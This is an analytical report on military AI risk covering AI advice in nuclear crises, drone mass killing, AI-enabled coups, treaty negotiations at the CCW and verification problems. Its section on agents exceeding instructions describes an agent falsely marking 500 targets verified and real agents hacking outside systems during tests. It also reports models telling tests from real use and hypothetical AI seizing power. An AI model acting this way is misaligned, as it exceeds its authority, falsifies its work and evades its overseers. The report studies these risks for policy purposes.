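Advice shapes decisions even when a person makes them. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised human control over nuclear use, but that models may still influence the assessments and options that reach a leader. If models that never made a concession in 21 games also left concessions out of the options they drafted, a president might have to choose among ways to fight, with no option to back down. This could do harm even if nobody followed a recommendation to launch. That models would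 leave out concessions is still a guess, since choosing an action in a game isn't the same task as drafting a list of options.

Models can also mislead a leader by making bad predictions. Payne's models forecast their opponent's next move, and in 6–11% of cases, depending on the model, they badly underestimated how aggressive it would be. Just before GPT-5.2 launched its tactical strikes in one game, Gemini predicted an all-out conventional attack. The models were predicting other models, so they might do better or worse at predicting humans. But an adviser that makes this kind of mistake could leave a government unprepared, even without ever recommending violence.

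The influence of bad advice depends on who receives it. The cadets in the West Point experiment seldom switched to wrong AI advice, but a president with many advisers is in a very different position. A direct test would compare how often teams of officials escalate the same simulated crisis when some teams have a model's advice and others don't. None of the studies in the table did this. Until one does, the safest way to use such a model is to ask it the same question several times in different words and treat any disagreement among the answers as a warning.

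## By what other routes could military AI contribute to a catastrophe?

Military AI that does not involve nuclear weapons would have to kill on an enormous scale by other means to cause a global catastrophe. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023), a chapter of *The Era of Global Risk*, sets the threshold at an event, or a series of directly connected events, that kills at least one million people within minutes to several years, across at least several regions of the world. This figure falls within the wide range left open by an earlier definition from Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, under which 10,000 deaths might not qualify and 10 million would.

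Any such threshold is debatable, as the three authors admit, and the regional condition excludes a lot. The Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of 1.5 to 2 million people in under four years, but nearly all of them died in Cambodia, so a strict reading of the definition would exclude these deaths.

Maas and colleagues conclude that autonomous weapons alone are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near future, and that AI combined with nuclear weapons is much more likely to cause one. They doubt that swarms of armed drones would kill more cheaply than the weapons of mass destruction states already have, that industry could make enough drones, or that an attacker could get them to the victims. These doubts are reasons to look for indirect routes, in which AI makes a large war or a mass killing more likely.

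### Fielding weapons before they are tested

Competition can push states to field systems they would rather test first. Suppose two rivals have each developed an AI weapon, and each can either test it thoroughly or field it now. In this table, higher numbers are better.

| | B tests first | B fields now |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests first** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A fields now** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

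A does better by fielding now, whether B tests (4 instead of 3) or fields (2 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so both field untested weapons and get 2, although both would get 3 by testing. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of such games for testing language models, includes one in which a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous strike drones.

The table leaves out accidents. If an untested weapon costs the state that fields it *c* points on average, fielding alone is worth 4 − c and fielding together is worth 2 − c. The game then depends on the size of *c*:

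- If *c* is below 1, it is still a prisoner's dilemma.
- If *c* is between 1 and 2, fielding pays only when the rival does it too. Both sides will test if each trusts the other to. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or stag hunt.
- If *c* is above 2, each side should test regardless of what the other does.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) both treat the race to build extremely capable AI as a trust dilemma, because such a system would also endanger the winner. That argument is weaker for ordinary weapons. A drone that hits the wrong lorry doesn't threaten the survival of the country that built it, so *c* may well be small. For software that warns of nuclear attack, *c* is much larger, because a false alarm could destroy both sides.

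*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives a prisoner's dilemma from a formula in which a state's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's. A state that slows down to make its AI safer loses security, so both states race. But on this formula alone, racing leaves both worse off only if ψ is above 1, meaning that a rival's gain hurts a state more than an equal gain of its own helps. If ψ is below 1, both are more secure after racing than if both had held back. In this situation, called deadlock, the states have no reason to sign an agreement unless they also worry about accidents.

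American officials seem to think *c* is small. Hegseth's memo, which listed testing among the possible "blockers", says that "speed wins", as Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* reports. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him saying that the department is "blowing up" such barriers. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* complains that the strategy measures success by how fast units adopt AI rather than how reliable it is. This is good evidence of pressure to skip tests, though it doesn't show which tests anyone has skipped.

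There is also some experimental evidence from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), in which 338 people raced in pairs. An unsafe move took a player 1.5 steps forward and a safe move took them one, but unsafe moves also raised the player's risk of a setback at the end. A planned comparison found no difference in how safely people played when the maximum risk was 90% instead of 60%. In unplanned analyses, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high after the rival had made one.

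The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. In one version of the analysis, being ahead made players less likely to choose an unsafe move, but the effect was barely statistically significant. In another version, it was not significant. Each single round was also a deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because both players earned more if both played unsafely than if both played safely. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

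The best objection to this route is that armed forces don't want weapons that fail. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang note in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) that a preference for reliable, predictable systems could outweigh the pressure for speed, and Maas and colleagues point out that accidents with early versions of a weapon can make a military less enthusiastic about it. Even a badly tested weapon would be very unlikely to kill a million people unless it started or widened a war.

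### Cheap autonomous weapons and mass killing

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, has estimated that inflicting 100,000 casualties with small autonomous drones would cost $40 million, a calculation that Maas and colleagues reproduce. He assumes that each drone costs $100, half of them succeed, and delivery doubles the total cost. The first row below shows his estimate, treating every casualty as a death, and the other rows change his assumptions.

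| Deaths | Price per drone | Share that succeed | Drones | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $100 | 50% | 200,000 | $40 million |
| 1 million | $100 | 50% | 2 million | $400 million |
| 1 million | $500 | 50% | 2 million | $2 billion |
| 1 million | $500 | 5% | 20 million | $20 billion |

A price of $500 is closer to what simple attack drones cost in Ukraine. The 5% row allows for people who take shelter once an attack begins and for defenders who shoot back. A large state could afford any of these sums. But it can also buy a Minuteman III missile with three nuclear warheads for about $48.5 million, by the chapter's figures, so it would have little use for a swarm that did the same job less reliably.

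The chapter's argument about supply is outdated. It cites a 2019 forecast that the world would buy about 2,000 military attack drones over the following decade. Ukraine alone reportedly made 2.2 million drones in 2024, already more than the 2 million in the table, though most were smaller and cheaper than the kind the forecast covered.

Those drones killed fewer than a million people, though. Most needed a pilot, many missed, and they flew mainly near the front. One expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, estimated that AI-enhanced drones caused between 1,000 and 100,000 additional casualties in that war. The range is so wide that it is little more than a guess, but even its upper end is a tenth of the threshold of a million deaths, and casualties usually include the wounded.

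Delivery is the harder problem, because small attack drones typically fly 10 or 20 kilometres and somebody has to bring them close to their targets. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 drones on lorries to the edges of Russian air bases. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation took more than 18 months to prepare. An attacker with 2 million drones would have to carry out the equivalent of about 17,000 such operations, in several parts of the world, before the victims' governments reacted.

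Much smaller drones would be easier to hide. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) claims that one deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit in a single large aircraft hangar. Its calculation gives the volume of a 4 × 4 × 2 centimetre box as 16 cubic centimetres, when it should be 32. With the correct figure, the drones would fill about 260,000 cubic metres, which would still fit in a very large hangar. But Maas and colleagues doubt that drones this small could do much beyond reconnaissance, because they can't carry enough power, computing or explosive.

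Armed groups are already using ordinary drones. Kempkey and colleagues report that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, with another 260 in the first half of 2023. At the 2023 rate, attacks that each killed one person would take about 1,900 years to kill a million people. They find that human skill, not knowledge of AI, has spread from war zones so far. They expect this spread to make terrorist attacks more likely to succeed, and consider it a "realistic possibility" that attacks will also become more severe. They warn that these judgements are about the direction of change, not its size.

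A government that turned autonomous weapons on its own population would have fewer problems with range and secrecy. Maas and colleagues mention genocide and internal repression as neglected cases. The Khmer Rouge's killings suggest that a government can commit mass murder without such weapons, but the regime needed thousands of people who were willing to kill. Autonomous weapons might remove that need.

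### Seizing power with few people

Coups often fail because soldiers refuse to take part. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but special forces would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, many of the troops he sent to parliament held back while lawmakers voted to overturn the order.

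Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argued in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove soldiers' ability to refuse orders as a check on leaders. A leader whose drones and robots did the work of soldiers would not have to persuade anyone to fire on a crowd. The same machines could then keep whoever seized power in place, because a regime that needs few soldiers and police has less reason to fear a mutiny. *AI-enabled coups* warns about AI systems that openly obey one person, systems that somebody has trained to have secret loyalties, and a small group having sole access to the most powerful models.

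*Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 forum post about an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, extends the argument to cyberattacks. Better hacking tools reduce the number of people needed to disrupt important systems at a critical moment. But to run the country afterwards, plotters who shut down the power grid would still have to get officials, police and the public to obey them.

No army today could take a capital without many people. Even Ukraine's drones need pilots, mechanics and drivers. The closest evidence that AI could reduce this need is Maven, which let 20 people match a targeting cell that once needed more than 2,000. That gives one small office far more power, though its staff still depend on aircrews and ground crews to carry out a strike.

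Governments could also restore the check by dividing control of AI forces among several institutions or by training models to refuse unlawful orders. A weapon that never refuses an order will also obey a usurper who has the right passwords. Armed forces may still resist trained refusals. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly about whether officers could rely on a model that might refuse an order.

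Most coups kill few people, so a coup would rarely meet the threshold of a million deaths by itself, but it could lead to mass killing or a war. Many people who worry about AI-enabled coups are more concerned that a dictatorship with loyal machines might never end, which a definition based on deaths doesn't cover.

### Wars that cost fewer soldiers

Replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons might also make governments more willing to go to war. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that a country which can attack without risking its own troops will face less scrutiny at home. Remote-controlled weapons have the same advantage, but they need operators and are easier to jam, so autonomous weapons could extend that advantage much more widely.

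Writers on AI risk often state this claim with more confidence than their sources allow. Garcia repeats it without evidence in the Global Challenges Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence*, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that "studies suggest" countries are more willing to start conflicts when they can use autonomous systems. The latter cites *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), a position paper that argues for the claim but doesn't measure the effect.

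Older evidence offers some support. The political scientist John Mueller found that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time American casualties rose tenfold. Low risk to soldiers has also weakened a legal check on war. In 2011 the Obama administration told Congress that it didn't need approval to continue the air campaign in Libya, partly because no American ground troops were fighting and the risk of American casualties was low.

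But Mueller measured support for wars that were already under way. And most of the aircraft over Libya had pilots, so a rich country could fight with little risk to its soldiers long before AI, and autonomy has less risk left to remove. Governments that can suppress dissent may not care much about casualties anyway. Russia, for example, has accepted huge losses in Ukraine. Cheap drones also help defenders, and an invader who expects to lose thousands of vehicles to them has a new reason not to attack.

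Even if wars became more common, most would kill far fewer than a million people. The larger danger is that one of them draws in the great powers. Kempkey and colleagues model this danger by multiplying four terms: how often smaller wars occur, how often great powers join on opposite sides, how often that creates pressure to escalate, and how often attempts to calm the crisis fail. If AI made small wars a fifth more common, the danger would rise by a fifth. But if governments managed to calm 99% of such crises and faster weapons cut this to 98%, the failure rate would go from 1% to 2% and the danger would double. On this model, AI's effect on crisis diplomacy could easily matter more than its effect on the number of wars.

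Kempkey and colleagues say that no Cold War proxy conflict grew into a great-power war, and they credit this to careful crisis management, including decisions that took hours rather than minutes. Their claim holds only if the Korean War doesn't count, although American and Chinese armies fought each other there for more than two years.

### AI agents that exceed their instructions

Suppose a commander tells an AI agent to clear a backlog of 500 unverified targets by morning. The agent has access to the database and marks all 500 as verified because that is the quickest way to finish. It has no hostile aim and nobody has hacked it, but no officer ordered or would have approved what it did. The loss of control that most worries researchers is a larger version of this, in which a system keeps acting this way and people can't easily stop it.

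The Pentagon's Agent Network project and its plan to put frontier models on secret networks are creating conditions that could contribute to a catastrophe. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, argue that spreading models such as Grok across these networks changes who has the authority to decide. Whether it does depends on what the models are allowed to do. An agent that can edit a target list has far more scope for harm than a chatbot that drafts memos.

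In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their own AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computers during tests. This is relevant to armed forces because the companies know their models better than any customer does and still failed to contain them. But the agents were taking hacking tests, so they went too far with a task that already involved breaking in, whereas an agent managing military supplies would have no such task. Classified networks are also cut off from the public internet, although that isolation keeps out the developer too, who might be the first to recognise that a model was misbehaving.

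The Federation of American Scientists distinguishes three views of where AI is heading: that it is overhyped, that it is powerful but manageable, and that it may become autonomous and far more capable than people. A misbehaving agent leads fairly directly to a catastrophe only on the third view. On the other two, the misbehavior is a serious fault that people eventually find and fix, unless the agent reaches nuclear systems first.

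Long wars could increase the risk of losing control of AI. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that a government short of staff may hand intelligence and coordination to AI, which would give a faulty system more information and power. They call loss of control the most speculative part of their analysis and decline to estimate it. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, and would have few people left to stop it from taking power for itself.

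### Ranking the routes by evidence

Each route has at least one step with real evidence behind it and at least one without.

| Rank | Route | Best evidence | Missing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fielding before testing | Official American policy treats testing as a barrier | A failure that starts or widens a major war |
| 2 | Spread and mass use of cheap weapons | Drone production in the millions; growing use by cartels | Autonomy and delivery on a vast scale |
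| 3 | Wars that are easier to start | Public support falls as casualties rise | Proof that autonomy changes decisions to go to war |
| 4 | Agents that exceed their instructions | Incidents at AI companies | A similar failure with access to weapons |
| 5 | Coups with few people | Coups that failed when soldiers held back | Machines that can replace those soldiers |

Fielding before testing ranks first, narrowly ahead of mass killing by drone, because its missing step is smaller. A faulty warning or targeting system could do damage through nuclear arsenals that already exist, while mass killing by drone needs a delivery system that nobody has built. Coups rank last, below AI agents exceeding their instructions, because agents have already done so outside the armed forces, while coups depend on forces that don't exist yet. That order could change quickly if an army began to use AI systems in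 place of the troops who guard its capital.

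## What have governments agreed about military AI?

As of December 2026, no treaty deals specifically with military AI. Treaties are the traditional way to build trust between rivals who would both prefer to test their weapons before using them. The laws of war apply to military AI, as they do to every weapon, but governments disagree about whether those laws need additions. They are discussing this in several places, but none of the talks has produced a binding limit. Some of the most detailed rules are those the Pentagon wrote for itself.

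| Track | Result by December 2026 | Whom it binds | How anyone could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN expert group on autonomous weapons | An agreed report and two more years of talks | Nobody | Nothing to check yet |
| UN General Assembly | Resolutions that call for negotiations | Nobody | Votes and voluntary statements |
| Responsible-AI summits | A declaration that 35 countries signed | Nobody (it is a political promise) | Signatories' own accounts |
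| US–China dialogue | An incident channel and regular talks, both announced | Nobody, as far as is public | Whether the other side answers |
| Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons | 2023 text, with an update ordered | The US Department of Defense | Internal reviews and reports to Congress |

### The draft text on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a framework treaty from 1980 that 128 countries have ratified. Its five protocols each deal with one problem, such as mines or blinding lasers, and bind only the states that accept them. Members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They decide by consensus, so any one government can block a decision.

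In 2023 the members told a group of government experts to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This meant drafting the contents of a possible treaty without deciding whether there would be one. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft called the "rolling text" and revised it for more than two years.

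The approach has two tiers. The first bans autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, for example because they can't tell soldiers from civilians. The second allows other autonomous weapons under conditions, such as limits on what types of target they attack and where and how long they operate, so that a commander can foresee what they will do.

The first tier adds less than it seems to, because the laws of war already forbid such weapons. In an August working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed going further and prohibiting autonomous systems that target people directly (ICRC, 2026). Under that rule, an army could still use a drone that targets tanks, within limits, but not one that targets infantry.

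A ban also depends on what counts as an autonomous weapon. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Hours before the experts adopted their final report, in den Bosch said for the record that whether a system meets the definition depends on what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended, according to a machine-generated United Nations transcript. On that reading, a government probably couldn't take a drone out of the category just by ordering an operator to supervise it.

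The definition covers a weapon if the people planning the attack name only a category of target and the weapon selects which objects to attack. It excludes a weapon if they have picked out a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation. It would therefore cover the Israeli Harpy, which looks for any radar, but not a Ukrainian drone whose pilot has locked on to a lorry. It also seems to exclude a swarm launched at one tank formation, although the chair didn't address what happens once the tanks scatter.

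The experts adopted their report by consensus on September 4, 2026. A list of documents from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, shows that a revised draft had gone out the day before. American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the text and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*. The requirement would have covered decision-support systems like Maven, which most of the talks leave out. It might not have prevented a strike like the one on Minab, because a person can check a target against the same outdated record the software relied on.

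The report still calls for control and human judgment, measures to reduce risk, and accountability. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judges the report a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations, despite its omissions. Türkiye accepted the report only on the understanding that "must" restates duties states already have and that "control" doesn't mean constant direct control. If other governments read the report the same way, it doesn't change any state's obligations.

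### The November 2026 Review Conference

By August 2026, more than 70 states, 66 of them CCW members, were ready to negotiate from the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. A year earlier, 42 states had said they were. The 66 are a bare majority of the CCW's 128 members, which would be enough to win a vote, but every member has a veto.

The conference opened in Geneva on November 16 and ended early on Saturday, November 21. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposed mandate shrank:

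1. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Friday afternoon this had become a "framework protocol", and hardly anyone knew what that was.
3. During the night it became an instrument with binding and non-binding parts, at first with a presumption that it would be a protocol and then without one.
4. At about 2 a.m. the text said "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
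5. By 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The experts now have two years to develop this instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that the path to a binding treaty was "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). It is open, but any member, including Russia, can block the contents and later their adoption as a protocol.

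Accounts differ on who was responsible. Løvold, who works for a group that wants a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States. RBC-Ukraine, citing *The Guardian*, reported that diplomats accused the Russian delegation of dragging out the talks in bad faith and said the Americans were looking for a text everyone could accept. Both accounts could be right, since the Americans could seek consensus and still prefer a weak text. According to the same report, South Korea, Japan and Türkiye also wanted a non-binding agreement.

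### What the main governments want

Russia argues that existing law fully covers weapons with AI, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. In September its delegate told the committee preparing the conference that he saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could make it easier to follow the laws of war. His remarks are in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another machine transcript. He also called the CCW, where Russia has a veto, the best place to discuss the subject and said that moving the discussion elsewhere would be counterproductive.

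The United States likewise holds that existing law is enough and prefers voluntary good practice to a treaty. American officials have long argued that autonomy can make attacks more precise. Under Trump, the country has come to oppose international control of AI in general. According to Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, the Americans at the conference suggested taking five years to agree on a mandate. She replied that governments have finished whole treaties in 15 months.

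China supports further rules within the CCW and, by *The Guardian*'s account, was open to a new protocol. Such rules may restrict China very little. In a 2018 paper, China said it wanted to discuss weapons that nobody can stop once they have started and that learn to exceed people's expectations. Hardly any army would want to buy such a weapon, so a ban based on that description would not restrict China's drone programmes.

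India also wants to keep the talks in the CCW and has called a binding treaty premature. In 2023, it voted against the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, arguing that a second forum would duplicate the CCW's work.

The treaty's supporters say that existing law was written for people and can't settle what a machine may decide. Austria told the preparatory committee that another round of discussion would solve nothing, and that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had jointly proposed negotiations. Brazil's ambassador complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

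Some supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons now want to negotiate it outside the CCW, as governments did when they banned landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Governments agreed on those treaties quickly because the states that objected stayed away. The United States, Russia, China and India have joined neither. Five European countries that border Russia have also left the landmine treaty since Russia invaded Ukraine. If the main producers of autonomous weapons didn't join a treaty, it could still discourage other armies and arms companies from using or making them, but it wouldn't restrain the rivals most likely to fight a nuclear war.

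### The General Assembly's resolutions

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, but its resolutions on weapons are only recommendations. In the autumn of 2025, 156 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in the Assembly's disarmament committee, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). The resolution asked CCW members to finish the experts' text "with a view to future negotiation". The United States and Russia voted against it, although the United States had supported the first such resolution in 2023.

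In October 2026 the committee approved a firmer text. The Red Cross described it, in a statement quoted by Anews, as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. Support has barely changed since the committee's first vote on the subject, in 2023, when 164 states were in favour, but states are now willing to ask for more. Voting for a resolution commits a state to much less than a treaty does, which helps explain why far more states voted for negotiations than told the CCW they were ready to begin them.

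A separate series of resolutions, led by the Netherlands and South Korea, covers military AI more broadly, including intelligence and decision support. The UN General Assembly adopted the first in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. The 2025 resolution, which the United States objected to, arranged informal discussions in Geneva in 2026. A separate vote on AI in nuclear command in autumn 2025 was much more divisive.

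This broader series of resolutions on military AI comes closer to addressing the uses of AI that have mattered in recent wars, such as decision-support systems, which even a strict CCW protocol could leave out. But the resolutions mainly ask governments to exchange views.

### The responsible-AI summits

The Netherlands and South Korea also started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, where governments discuss good practice with companies and researchers. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. A similar number, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed document in Seoul in 2024.

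At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration. Britain, France, Germany, Canada, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not. The declaration sets out 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment and thorough testing. Delegates told reporters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some governments reluctant to sign, so the smaller number of signatories doesn't only reflect governments' views of the principles.

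The declaration has no inspectors or penalties, and the two largest military powers have not joined it. It encourages governments to share information about how they oversee military AI, but only where national security permits. A defence ministry could still use the principles as a checklist when it buys software, which would probably help most in countries that have no detailed rules yet.

### The US–China dialogue

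After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

There is little public evidence that the dialogue covers military use. According to RBC-Ukraine, American delegates said in Geneva that Xi and Trump had discussed the need for human control of autonomous weapons at the November summit of APEC, a group of Pacific economies. This is one government's account, and it doesn't show that officials will work on the subject. The same delegation declined to support a binding treaty.

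An incident channel could be useful even without limits on weapons. If a Chinese naval drone rammed an American ship because of a software fault, a quick explanation might stop the Americans from treating it as an attack, provided they believed it. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for avoiding collisions at sea, and their navies met every year to discuss incidents. Neither side had to give up any ships. But a channel works only if both sides answer, and China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

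### Directive 3000.09 and other national rules

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires senior officials to approve most of them twice, before formal development and again before fielding. It doesn't ban any type of weapon. Developers must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, and that operators can limit the time and area in which it attacks. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, and so are supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks. The deputy defense secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

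These rules bind in practice because they affect whether a programme goes ahead. But they are the department's own policy, and the update that the White House ordered was due by the end of October 2026. Hegseth's January strategy may already have weakened the directive, because his monthly board can waive requirements that the law doesn't set, which include most of those in the directive.

Congress lets the Pentagon set its own policy on autonomous weapons but requires notice within 30 days of any revision. The department must also report regularly until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Lawmakers can therefore check some of what the department does in this area, though foreign governments mostly cannot.

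Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges its parties to review whether a new weapon would break international law. Russia and China are parties. The United States, India and Türkiye are not, though the United States carries out such reviews as a matter of policy. States rarely publish the results. Civilian AI laws do little to regulate military AI because they commonly exempt it.

### Why software is harder to verify than missiles

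New START, the American–Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads. A missile is large, expensive and slow to replace, so a count stays accurate for some time.

Sampling works well for such objects. If 50 of a country's 1,000 missiles secretly carry a banned part, inspectors who open 60 at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But if the banned item is a program that lets drones choose their own targets, the owner can delete it before the visit and reinstall it the next day, and the inspectors will find nothing however many drones they open.

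Governments are also unwilling to share their code. Türkiye insisted in September that nothing in the experts' report should require states to disclose source code or training data. It has commercial reasons for secrecy, as a major exporter of drones, and also a military one, because an enemy that could study a targeting model could learn which decoys fool it.

Inspectors could avoid reading the code by comparing hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A state could register the hash of its approved software, and inspectors could later check that a drone carried the same version. They would still have to trust the computer that reported the hash, and someone would have to establish that the approved version complied with the limit. Even complete access to the software might not be enough to establish that, because nobody can tell from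 a neural network's millions of numbers how it will behave in every situation.

A promise of human control is even harder to check, because it is about how people use the software. Records that nobody can secretly alter could show who approved each strike and how long they took to decide. A state might let investigators see these records after a disaster, but it would be very unlikely to show them to a rival during a war.

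Treaties can work without inspectors. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no inspection system, and no army is known to have used such lasers widely since. But armies gave up little by accepting that ban, whereas many expect autonomous drones to be central to how they fight. A government that suspected its rival of breaking a ban on those drones would therefore have a much stronger reason to break it too.

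## Which AI risk assessments leave military use out?

Treaty talks on military AI might go faster if governments had a shared account of the facts, as they do on climate change. Two reports from 2026 summarise the science of AI for governments, but a UN resolution limits one to non-military uses, and the other has no chapter on military use. The European Union's AI Act exempts military systems, and the leading developers' safety frameworks are mainly about criminals, terrorists and misbehaving models. One ranking of AI companies covers military work, but this probably has little effect on the companies' grades.

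### The two international reports

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has no section on armed forces in its chapter on risks. The chapter's eight sections cover criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliability, loss of control, jobs and human autonomy. The report, to which more than 100 experts contributed, assesses general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. It concentrates on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and leaves out topics such as privacy and copyright that the 2025 edition covered.

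The scope statement doesn't exclude armed forces, though. A chatbot that helps staff write target lists is general-purpose AI whoever uses it. The software that spots vehicles in drone footage and the tracker in a Ukrainian attack drone each do only one job, so both would probably fall outside the report even if it had a military chapter.

Some of the findings still matter to armies. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before deployment. A defence ministry that tests a model before fielding it has the same problem.

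The UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI, which published its first findings in July 2026, has a much firmer limit on its scope. The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) explains that the panel doesn't address military AI or lethal autonomous weapons because the General Assembly restricted its work to "the non-military domain". The panel applies the same limit to chemical and biological weapons, so its mandate covers a terrorist who uses a chatbot to make a pathogen but not a state weapons laboratory that uses the same chatbot.

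Readers can easily miss that the UN panel left out military causes, because it explains this on page 45 and its executive summary warns of "catastrophic outcomes" without mentioning the exclusion. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, co-chairs the panel and chairs a separate report. He and his colleagues say they aim to complement broader assessments such as the panel's, but neither report covers military use.

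### How the UN panel got its limit

Diplomats tightened the wording on military AI as they negotiated the resolution that created the panel. The second revision of the UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) only described an earlier agreement, the Global Digital Compact, as dealing with the non-military domain. By June 24, 2025, the third revision stated that the resolution itself "does not touch" military AI. The panel might still have argued that its research could cover the subject, but the fourth revision, of July 17, extended the limit to "the activities of the Panel". The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), kept those words, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote on August 26.

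The drafts don't show which governments wanted the change. But the UN General Assembly had already separated the two subjects in December 2024, when its first resolution on military AI, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, stated that it didn't cover civilian AI. A frontier model used by both students and intelligence analysts falls under both subjects, but only civilian AI has a scientific panel.

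### The European Union's exemption

The AI Act's military exemption covers only systems used exclusively for defence or national security. A company that sells the same system to hospitals and to an army still has to follow the Act.

The Act also sets duties for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The military exemption refers to AI systems rather than models, so these duties almost certainly still apply to a developer that sells a model in Europe, even if a defence ministry also uses it.

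Even so, the duties produce little information about military use. Developers can meet them by following a code of practice, which lists four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The risk that an army follows a model's bad advice about a target doesn't fit any of the four well. The Act also doesn't cover a version of a model supplied only to American agencies, such as Anthropic's Claude Gov, because it isn't on the European market.

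### What the developers test for

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which ranks nine AI companies, summarises how they define the harms they want to prevent.

| Company | Harms the framework addresses |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Extreme risks, such as threats to human existence, under one policy; more than 50 deaths in one incident, or $1 billion in damage, under another |
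| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Google DeepMind | Misuse (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation), and risks from misaligned models and automated AI research |

A war could easily cause harm on the scale that Anthropic and OpenAI describe, but their frameworks mostly deal with people misusing a model or a model escaping control. A typical test measures whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. If it could, the developer adds safeguards, such as training it to refuse such requests and blocking suspicious accounts.

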